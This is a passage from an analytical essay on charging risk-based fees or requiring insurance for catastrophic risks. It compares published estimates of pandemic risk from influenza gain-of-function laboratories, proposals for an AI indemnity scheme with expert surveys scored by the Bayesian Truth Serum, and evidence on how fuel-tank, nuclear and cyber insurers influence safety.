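If the firm pays a $9.9 million fee as well as its premium, it pays for all the harm it is expected to do. A firm worth $2 billion could never pay for the accident, but it can afford $9.9 million a year. (It would still lose its own assets in the accident, so it would pay about $20,000 a year too much.)

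With insurance alone, halving the chance of the trillion-dollar accident saved the firm only $60,000 a year. With the fee, it saves about $5 million, which is also what society gains. The redesign that eliminated the $5 billion accident but tripled the chance of the larger one would now raise the fee to $29.7 million, so the firm would reject it. This assumes that the public body knows the probabilities and updates the fee when they change.

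### A central assessment of dangerous research

Farquhar and colleagues propose that a body commissioned by the state analyse the risks of an area of research and put a monetary value on them. Laboratories would pay that amount as a fee to a central authority before doing the work. The authority could spend the money on the risk assessment and on preparing for accidents and attacks. Nobody would have to put a price on the benefits of the research, which can be hard to establish. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far research that modifies potential pandemic viruses has led directly to vaccines.

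The government could impose the fee without persuading any insurer to enter the market. It could also charge for harm that courts would struggle to trace to a laboratory, such as a terrorist attack that used the laboratory's published findings. Assessors would only need to estimate beforehand how likely such misuse was.

That is still hard, but Gryphon Scientific found some ways to start in its study for the US government. According to its slides in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), if someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. Laboratories monitor and isolate workers who may be infected, but nobody would be monitoring the infected member of the public.

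For published findings, Gryphon counted a risk only if the dangerous method was not already public. A fee based on this rule would fall on the first laboratory to publish a method, not on laboratories that repeated it. The authority would have to collect the fee before publication.

Gryphon's assessment was 1,001 pages long and was done under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. That cost is low if one assessment can set the fees for dozens of laboratories, but it would be high if every experiment needed its own.

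### The fee for one laboratory for one year

Governments convert deaths into dollar amounts using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Farquhar and colleagues would use a figure like this but don't specify one. The calculations here assume $10 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of making influenza viruses that might spread easily between people. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, had reported 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection would spread worldwide at 5 to 60 per cent, which gives a 0.01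 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill 1 to 60 per cent of the people it infected.

They estimate a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million seems to be a mistake. If 24 per cent of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1 per cent of them died, about 17 million would die. A 0.01 per cent chance of 17 million deaths is 1,700 expected deaths, which is close to their 2,000. At $10 million per death, the laboratory's fee would be between $17 billion and $14 trillion a year.

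In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier used the same accident reports but reached a very different answer. His laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had made one of the airborne H5N1 strains. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he assumed less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided that rate by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it by 65 per cent for vaccination and by a further 80 per cent for antiviral drugs.

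He also thought an infected worker would be much less likely to pass the virus on. He divided that chance by 100 because vaccines and drugs would reduce how much virus the worker shed, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people. He concluded that his ten-person laboratory would have an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

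Fouchier doesn't estimate a death toll but considers the 2014 paper's estimate unrealistic. Even if every such infection started a pandemic that killed 17 million to 1.4 billion people, his laboratory would cause only 0.0005 to 0.04 expected deaths a year, and its fee would be $5,000 to $420,000.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They pointed out that workers in the reported laboratories often had vaccines and drugs too, so Fouchier had counted that protection twice. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, and sealed cabinets don't prevent that. They also noted that an absence of infections does not prove the rate is tiny. Zero viral infections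 in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 per cent, not far below their own estimate of 0.2 per cent.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that Fouchier's extra precautions deserve some allowance, but their argument is stronger than his. His estimate of once in 33 billion years depends on a long chain of assumptions, and the chance that one of them is badly wrong is much larger than the risk he calculated. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that their lowest estimate is right, the fee should be at least $17 million.

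Gryphon's numbers fall in between. It knew of no infections at about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had gone unnoticed. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, combined this guess with Gryphon's figures for stricter containment and for the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, and got a 1.8 in 10 million chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. He assumed about 90 million deaths, which gives 16.4 expected deaths a year and a fee of $164 million.

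Klotz, who wants to ban the research, thinks the true figure may be 50 times higher, because an infected researcher could start a pandemic without first causing a local outbreak. That would make the fee $8.2 billion. But Gryphon's figure for local outbreaks reflects the monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers, so leaving it out entirely probably overstates the risk.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) used two estimates from Gryphon's report, a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic from all such research in the United States, and 4 million to 80 million deaths from an escape of ordinary influenza. These imply 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Gryphon counted about 40 American groups that did or could do this kind of work, and the table divides these deaths equally among them.

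| Estimate | Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1,700 to 1.4 million | $17 billion to $14 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from Gryphon's report | 2 to 2,000 | $20 million to $20 billion |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's report | 16.4 | $164 million |
| Fouchier's probability with Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls | 0.0005 to 0.04 | $5,000 to $420,000 |

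The highest fee is almost 3 billion times the lowest. Most of this gap comes from different estimates of the probability of a pandemic. For the same death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby's fee would be between 3 million and 33 million times Fouchier's. Using a different value of life would change every fee by the same factor, so the ratios between them would stay the same.

A fee of $20 million a year would probably end the research at most laboratories, and one of $17 billion certainly would. Only a fee based on Fouchier's estimate would let it continue. Scientists who disagree about whether to allow the experiments would therefore also disagree about the fee.

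Better data could narrow the gap. Ritterson and Casagrande explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that they had to give relative risks in Gryphon's assessment because the data for absolute risks did not exist. They thought human error was the main cause of accidents, but they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they used error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents. They asked for $5 million a year for biosafety research and accident tracking, about a thousandth of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' budget.

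Relative risks are still useful for setting fees. Gryphon estimated that a worker was 3 per cent as likely to catch SARS in a level 3 laboratory as to catch seasonal influenza in a level 2 laboratory. An authority could base part of its fee on that ratio, but it would need at least one absolute figure to set the level of the fees.

### A fee that ignores care

The American government has charged a catastrophe fee before. It sold nuclear power companies an indemnity, a promise to pay for harm beyond what their private insurance covered. The government set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

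At a hypothetical rate of $10 per megawatt, the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would pay $30,000 a year, whether it trained the operators well or cut the training budget. A company could reduce the fee by designing a smaller reactor, but not by running the plant more safely once it was built. A rate a thousand times higher would discourage some companies from building reactors, but it still wouldn't reward the others for operating theirs safely.

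Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting a single price for each broad category of research. This would not reward a laboratory for taking more care either, though the laboratory could still save money by switching to a cheaper category.

### An indemnity programme for AI

Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity for AI developers, with a fee that reflects risk. Developers would have to join if they trained models above some threshold of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. They would pay a fee for each training run based on its effective compute.

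A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Every year or so, it would survey experts on how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute was to cause each disaster. The experts would include developers, because they know things about their models that the government doesn't. If the survey implied a 1 in 100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the fee would be $10 million per training run. The agency would keep the same fee scale until the next survey, and a developer that had skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model.

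Trout thinks this would be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer. It might also be more secure, because developers could report how dangerous they thought a model was without revealing how it worked.

But a fee that depends only on compute has much the same fault as the nuclear fee, because a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of the same size. The agency could reduce this problem by asking experts about particular safeguards and charging less to developers that used those safeguards.

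Otherwise, a developer could lower the rate only by making AI safer in general, and that would lower its competitors' fees too. If five developers each paid $10 million and one of them discovered how to halve the risk, the industry would save $25 million but the discoverer would save only $5 million. Trout would therefore use the fees to help pay for safety research, through a matching formula known as quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to support, and each project would receive

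(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $25 million, of which $20 million would be public money. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the project would get $5 million and no public money. The formula rewards projects that many developers find useful, but it also rewards a developer that can pass itself off as five. Trout accepts that the government would need defences against fraud.

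### Paying experts to be honest

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody can check. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

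Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the number whose logarithm is the average of their logarithms). Experts also earn points for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 experts have to say whether the risk from a training run is high or low. Those who have seen warning signs in their own work think it is high. Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 40 per cent or 10 per cent of experts have seen such signs. An expert who has seen them takes this as evidence that they are common, and predicts that 34 per cent will answer "high". An expert who hasn't seen them predicts 22 per cent. If everyone is honest, the scores are as follows.

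| | 40% have seen signs | 10% have seen signs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share answering "high" | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted share answering "high" | 26% | 23% |
| Score for answering "high" | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for answering "low" | −0.20 | +0.16 |

An expert who has seen the signs now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that 40 per cent of experts have seen them. She expects to gain 0.17 points by answering "high" and to lose 0.12 by answering "low". An expert who hasn't seen them puts that chance at 40 per cent, and expects to gain 0.02 points by answering "low" and to lose 0.33 by answering "high". Both do best by telling the truth, provided they expect most of the others to be honest and have no other reason to lie.

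### Liars and honest mistakes

Developers do have another reason to lie, because reporting a lower probability reduces their fee. Suppose the agency averages 100 experts' probabilities and arrives at a fee of $100 million. A developer that reports zero instead of something near the average lowers the fee by about 1 per cent and saves $1 million per run. At $10,000 a point, the expert who has seen the signs earns about $3,000 more by being honest, so the reward for honesty would have to be more than 300 times larger to outweigh the developer's saving.

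Trout suggests either greatly raising the reward or ignoring a developer's own answer when the agency calculates that developer's fee. The second option is cheaper, but the developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees, which would still depend on its answer.

Developers could also collude to understate the risk. If five of the 100 respondents were developers and all five reported zero, each would save about 4 per cent, even if the agency ignored a developer's own answer when setting its charge. Trout would fine developers for colluding, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers. These precautions are sensible, but AI is a small field, and many of the best-informed experts may hope to work for a developer or own shares in one.

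The method also stops working if respondents already know what the others think. If everyone correctly predicts that 30 per cent will answer "high", both answers score zero, so respondents have no incentive to answer honestly. Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. But they could still learn what others think from other people's surveys of AI researchers, and Trout cites one with thousands of respondents.

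Honest mistakes could distort the fee much more than five liars would. The score depends only on what other people say, so experts who share a mistaken belief lose nothing by reporting it. Even if Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had all answered a survey on influenza research sincerely, they would still have disagreed by a factor of millions.

The agency would then have to decide how to combine their answers. The ordinary average of Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01 per cent and Fouchier's 3 in 100 billion is about 0.005 per cent. With 17 million deaths valued at $10 million each, the fee would be $8.4 billion. The geometric mean is about 5 in 100 million, which would make the fee about $9 million. An ordinary average lets a few very worried experts determine the fee. With a geometric mean, understatement has more effect, because five respondents out of 100 could halve the fee by giving answers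 a million times too low. Trout leaves this choice open and says that the Bayesian Truth Serum needs more testing.

### Choosing between a fee and insurance

Unlike insurers, officials don't lose their own money when they charge too little. Farquhar and colleagues expect interested parties to press regulators for the estimates they want, and think this pressure is more likely to succeed because the estimates depend so heavily on judgement. An agency could cite Fouchier and charge $5,000 to please virologists, or cite Lipsitch and Inglesby and charge $17 billion to stop the research. Publishing the calculation would at least let outsiders see which assumptions determined the fee.

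The insurer's advantage is greatest for accidents that happen often enough for it to correct its mistakes, and small for an accident expected once in 100,000 years. This is a reason to have insurers cover the first few billion dollars of harm and to charge a fee for the rest, like the invented firm's $9.9 million fee.

A fee is clearly better when nobody can tell who caused the harm. At Pirbright, the authority could have charged both the Institute and Merial for the risk from their shared drains, without waiting to find out whose virus escaped. It could also have included in the fee the losses of farmers whose animals stayed healthy, which English law excluded. But it would still have had to decide how much of the risk came from each organisation.

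However, victims may be worse off with a fee than with insurance. They can claim from an insurer up to the policy's limit, but a fee gives them nothing unless the law also lets them claim from the government. Farquhar and colleagues point out that victims might then receive their money sooner, because no court would have to establish liability. But the government would be unlikely to have collected enough. At $9.9 million a year, the invented firm would take 100,000 years to pay in $990 billion, and a hundred firms like it would take 1,000 years. Taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall after almost any large accident, or the whole amount if the government had already spent the fees on research. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof when a disaster threatens human existence. A fee for that kind of risk can only help prevent the disaster.

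The government also has to decide who gets the money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would most naturally give it to the public health and disaster agencies that would bear the cost of an accident. They leave open whether countries should share it, since a pandemic would spread across borders. The size of the fee also depends on whether the government counts deaths abroad. Americans make up less than 5 per cent of the world's population, so if the US government counted only American deaths, it might charge a laboratory less than a twentieth of the expected harm.

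## How insurers set safety standards, and when they do not

Besides charging a dangerous firm more, an insurer can send an engineer to inspect its plant, ask for a new valve and refuse to renew the policy until the owner installs it. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, argue that insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because they have better information and compete for customers. Other scholars think insurers rarely do more than offset some of the carelessness that insurance itself causes.

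### The tools and the information they need

An insurer's most basic tool is the price of cover. American car insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for a hidden transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so the device protects other people's cars too. This gives an insurer that covers many cars a reason to encourage the device that no single driver has. To set the discount, the insurer has to know that the car has the device and how much the device reduces theft. Insurers can also raise the price after a claim, which requires only a record of past claims, but claims have to be fairly common before an insurer can tell carelessness from bad luck.

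Some insurers monitor their customers directly. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to be monitored tended to be safer already, and they became 30 per cent safer once monitored.

An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. It then doesn't need to calculate a discount, but it must know that the precaution works and that the customer keeps it up. For example, many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that a company may have multi-factor authentication but forget to switch it on for some old accounts.

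An inspector might notice this, but inspectors are expensive. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect a landfill's construction and waste disposal, which makes sense when one site could produce a very large claim. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Inspecting also carries a legal risk. Courts have sometimes held insurers liable after they took on safety work for a customer, which discourages other insurers from offering it.

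An insurer needs less information to refuse coverage, because it only has to decide that the risk is worse than it will accept. If insurance is compulsory, a business has to close when every insurer refuses it, but if only one refuses, the business can go to another insurer.

After an accident, the insurer can investigate whether the customer told the truth on the application and kept to the policy's terms. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that this is much cheaper than checking every applicant, since only a few ever make a claim. The threat of refusing to pay works only if the evidence survives and the customer still has something to lose. A laboratory whose virus has killed a million people is bankrupt even if the insurer pays, so it has nothing more to lose if the insurer refuses.

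Insurers can also try to make a whole industry safer. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists seven ways that liability insurers regulate, including research and dealings with public regulators. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. To do this, insurers need to know what causes losses across the industry, but not which customers are careful.

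Insurers don't always gain when risks fall. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers as a group can profit from keeping risks high, because frightened people buy more insurance. They suggest that insurers might lobby to keep them high. Trout thinks compulsory insurance weakens this motive, since customers would have to keep buying cover after the risk had fallen.

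### Boilers, electrical goods and nuclear reactors

Insurers have been inspecting dangerous machinery since the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Boilers suited this approach because a trained inspector could find corrosion or a faulty safety valve before it caused an explosion.

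As electricity spread, fire insurers could not examine every lamp and wire their customers bought. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, set up a testing laboratory in Chicago with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products and lets manufacturers label the ones that pass. Insurers could then look for the label instead of running their own tests.

Both examples show that insurers will pay for safety work, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. Boilers also became safer because engineers built them from better steel and states passed boiler safety laws. There was no similar country without boiler insurers for comparison.

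In nuclear power, it is also hard to tell how much the insurer contributes to safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool, employs its own nuclear engineers, who share their inspection reports and recommendations with the plants' owners, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects all these plants too.

The industry also has a customer-owned insurer, or mutual, called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of lost power. Members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts its own inspections and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which the Institute brought about the dismissal of a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer by showing the company's board and the Commission the warnings the two executives had ignored.

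This is strong evidence that an industry can police itself, but weaker evidence about the effect of premiums. The executives lost their jobs because the board and the regulator found out about the warnings, not because the company's insurance became too expensive. Power companies also had unusually good reasons to watch one another. A bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and they share the cost of a large accident at any member's plant.

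### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks provide much better evidence, because one state changed how it insured them and its neighbours did not. Most of these tanks are at petrol stations, and before 1990 nearly all were bare steel, which rusts. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana between 1990 and 2003.

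Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate the neighbours. Most owners needed either $1 million of private insurance or coverage from a state fund. All three states set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's age or material. The funds raised most of their money from a fuel tax.

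By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Indiana's fund continued without major changes.

Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A leak added 10 to 20 per cent to the premium. Yin and colleagues also compared three insurers' prices for 1997 and found that one refused to cover a 1975 bare steel system with no protection against rust.

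These differences were large enough to affect when an owner replaced a tank. At Zurich's prices, replacing three 25-year-old tanks immediately rather than a year later saved about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimated that spending the money a year early would cost the owner about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would have had the same cost without any savings on premiums.

The table shows how many leaks there were each year per 100 sites, counting sites that had closed.

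| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. With about 26,000 sites, that comes to roughly 400 fewer leaks a year and 3,200 over eight years. The average clean-up cost $125,000, so Yin and colleagues put the total saving at about $400 million.

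However, Michigan started with older tanks and the highest leak rate, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that comparison, the switch to private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the study. These sites cut their number of tanks by 16 per cent in Michigan, while tanks per site barely changed in the other two states. The rest of the extra improvement came from sites that closed. Similar proportions of sites closed in all three states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more.

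The closures are weaker evidence for insurance. The Michigan sites that eventually closed were already leaking 1.7 times as often as those in Illinois before the switch. Federal rules also required every old tank to have rust protection by the end of 1998, so many of the worst sites would probably have closed or replaced their tanks anyway.

Owners with private insurance had a little more reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners did so, because the fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked for leaks when an owner removed a tank. But nobody had good data on unreported leaks.

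The published margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for any other change that affected only Michigan. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues asked researchers to repeat the study in those states.

The fuel tank programme also shows how insurance can make a regulator's job easier. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that officials don't have the resources to check how well every station manages its tanks. They can much more easily check whether each station has insurance, and leave the insurer to monitor the tanks.

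The most important limit of the Michigan study is that the state funds were also a kind of insurance, one that paid for leaks but did not charge careless owners more. The study therefore shows that insurance priced by risk leads to fewer leaks than flat-rate insurance, but not that insured stations leak less than stations that have to pay for their own leaks.

### Whether insurers do more than undo moral hazard

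That missing comparison is central to the case against regulation by insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz, two law professors whose 2022 article Trout discusses, accept that insurers price risk, inspect firms and refuse customers, but they think these measures mostly limit the moral hazard that insurance creates and seldom make firms safer than they would be without insurance.

For the same reason, they don't count a deductible as a safety tool. It is the part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour, which may be true but doesn't show that customers with a deductible are more careful than they would be without any insurance.

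Competition also limits how much insurers will spend on safety. An insurer with a fifth of the market pays the full cost of developing a safer design but gets only about a fifth of the savings on claims. If it teaches a customer to be safer, a competitor that did none of the work can offer that customer a lower price. Customers may also resent the insurer's interference and leave.

A single insurer for the whole market would keep all the savings from preventing losses. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance which found that monopoly insurers invested more in prevention. But under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with normal practice in the industry, so a monopoly insurer could reduce claims by keeping normal practice undemanding. Strict liability would remove this motive, because the insurer would have to pay whether or not the firm had followed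 normal practice.

### What cyber insurers could not see

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The government and the industry hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers update most policies every year, so they were supposed to keep up with hackers better than lawmakers could.

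The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry rather than on its defences. A company that spent millions on security would pay about the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size.

Cyber insurers had little data because companies had to report breaches of personal information but could keep most other incidents secret. The data also became outdated as hackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, and afterwards they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

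Insurers also struggled to judge their customers' defences. Testing a large company's complicated network properly takes experts and time, so most insurers sent out long questionnaires instead. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the checks light. An insurer that insisted on a thorough test could lose business to a less demanding competitor.

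Even after a breach, insurers didn't always learn what had gone wrong. The lawyers they supplied to oversee the investigation sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. This could save money on one claim but make the next breach harder to prevent. Trout considers this kind of legal manoeuvring the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and recommends clearer and stricter liability so that insurers gain less from it.

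Cyber insurance probably had some effect. Schwarcz and Wolff say that many insurers require firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, although insurers often lack good evidence about which of these work best. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Software companies and regulators were also encouraging it.

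Schwarcz and Wolff argue mainly from how insurers set prices and check customers, not from a comparison of breaches at insured and uninsured companies. This is good evidence of why premiums failed to reward security, but it is less conclusive about whether insurance made companies safer overall.

According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such information. Some proposals for AI would have licensed private verifiers check it.

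### Why fuel tanks and cyber came out differently

Trout argues that success depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. The table applies these conditions to the two cases.

| | What Trout considers favourable | Fuel tanks | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies | Thousands of sites, many of them small businesses | Companies of all sizes |
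| Size of policy | Large | $1 million | From small to very large |
| Cause of loss | Accidental and slow to change | Mostly rust | Mostly hackers who adapt |
| Liability | Clear and strict | Owner must clean up any leak | Often a matter for lawyers |
| Insurer | A specialist or a mutual | Commercial insurers | Mostly general commercial insurers |
| Market | One insurer or a few | Several competing insurers | Many competing insurers |

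Fuel tank insurance fit most of these conditions poorly. The customers and policies were small, and the insurers competed with one another. If Trout is right about large customers, cyber insurers should make more effort, at least for their biggest policies. Trout says a few major insurers are investing in models and safety services for those policies.

The cause of loss and the clarity of liability explain much better why insurers set safety standards for some risks but not others. A storage tank's age and material predict whether it will leak, and an insurer can learn both from a form. A cyber insurer also uses a form, but a company can answer every question truthfully and still have a weakness that a hacker will find. Hackers, unlike rust, also change their methods when defenses improve.

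This suggests that an insurer doesn't need large customers or a monopoly if it can cheaply observe the right things. When it can't, these other conditions matter more, because somebody has to pay for the inspections. Trout lists all of these conditions but doesn't say how much weight each deserves, so the list could explain almost any result after the fact. It would be more useful for prediction if it put observable causes first.

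The two studies also used different benchmarks. Yin and colleagues compared private insurance with a badly designed public fund, while Schwarcz and Wolff compared cyber insurance with what its supporters had promised. Cyber insurers might look better if compared with a public fund that paid for every breach and charged every company the same price.

### From frequent losses to rare disasters

Trout thinks insurance does more good against catastrophic pollution than against frequent, minor pollution. On minor pollution, Trout cites one study that found a net hazard effect and another, from China, that found at best a weak benefit. Trout's evidence on catastrophic pollution includes both fuel tank papers.

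The Michigan study is about frequent losses, although a leaking tank can ruin its owner and contaminate a town's water. Even after the switch, Michigan had almost six leaks a year for every 100 working sites. An insurer that covered 5,000 of them would have seen nearly 300 leaks a year, enough to learn quickly which tanks were dangerous.

By contrast, suppose an insurer covers 100 plants that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster in any year. It can expect one disaster a century. If it rated half the plants as riskier, and they really were twice as dangerous as the others, it would need thousands of years of claims to confirm its ratings.

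Trout replies that insurers don't rely on past claims for catastrophic risks. When a risk is new but modest, they often sell a little cover and wait to see what claims come in. An insurer that could lose billions in one accident can't wait, so it has to model how the accident might happen. Insurers have built such models for nuclear accidents, hurricanes and terrorism.

In the 2024 paper, Trout goes further and argues that the usual obstacles to insurers' safety work would disappear for catastrophic AI risks. Cover would be compulsory, so customers couldn't avoid strict insurers by going without it. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so no competitor could copy their research or undercut them.

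This is a good reason to expect insurers to make an effort, and the engineers at American Nuclear Insurers are evidence that they can. But the argument depends on a law that keeps insurers in the market, since they usually leave when a new catastrophic risk appears. It is also not evidence that the effort makes disasters rarer, because an insurer can spend a lot on a model that leaves out the accident that eventually happens.

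Insurers are better at setting safety standards for rare disasters when there are warning signs they can inspect. A nuclear inspector can check pumps and training records, and there are good engineering reasons to think a plant with neglected pumps is closer to a meltdown. Someone inspecting a virus laboratory could likewise check air filters and protective equipment, but would find it much harder to tell whether the laboratory's next paper would help a terrorist. Trout accepts that insurers find deliberate misuse especially difficult.

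He and Faure (2018), in *Regulation by catastrophe insurance*, compared how natural disaster insurers in Britain, the United States, France, Japan and Turkey use prices, policy terms, safety services, claims handling and refusals to insure. They concluded that insurers could help to reduce losses, but that government intervention limited them in many countries. For example, an insurer that has to charge everyone the same price can't charge less to people who build away from a river.

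Even where insurers have more freedom, earthquake insurance is only a partial test of whether insurance can regulate catastrophic risk. A homeowner can strengthen a house against an earthquake but can't make the earthquake less likely. A laboratory can cause a pandemic, so its insurer needs to reduce the chance of one as well as the damage.

Some disasters also take so long to appear that insurers' tools for making companies safer stop working. People breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the largest lawsuits came decades later. By then the company responsible might no longer exist, and a higher premium could not change what it had done. The underwriter who had set the price too low might also have retired.

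Insurance may create less moral hazard when the risk is rare. Trout cites experiments by Mol and colleagues in which insurance reduced people's care less when the chance of a loss was very low than when it was higher, possibly because people ignore very unlikely losses whether or not they are insured. If companies behave the same way, an insurer covering rare risks has less moral hazard to overcome before it makes anyone safer. But the experiments involved individuals, and a company with its own safety department may respond differently.

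Insurers can also act before a disaster has ever happened. In the 1990s people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Insurers excluded these failures from policies and pushed customers to fix their systems. They had no claims history for this risk, but they knew what would cause the failures and when they would happen.

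## What private insurers will and will not cover

A compulsory insurance law works only if someone will sell the insurance. Insurers call a risk insurable if they expect to profit from covering it at a price customers will pay. In practice, this depends on whether the insurer can calculate the chance of a loss, whether policyholders' losses are independent of one another, whether it is clear what happened and who caused it, whether there is a limit to how large a loss can be, and whether customers can afford the premium.

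Most of these questions appear in a list of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied the list to generative AI. According to CSIS, the association found that generative AI failed three criteria, had trouble with five and passed one. The failures included the size of the maximum possible loss and insurers' limited knowledge of how their customers use AI.

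### A virus leak and an AI accident

The chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic is hard to calculate, as the dispute between Fouchier and his critics showed. With frontier AI, the insured system also changes during the policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent (a system that works with little supervision) can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. It also estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This might help an insurer price a chatbot's mistakes, but the worst losses grew over the same period and the data contain no catastrophes.

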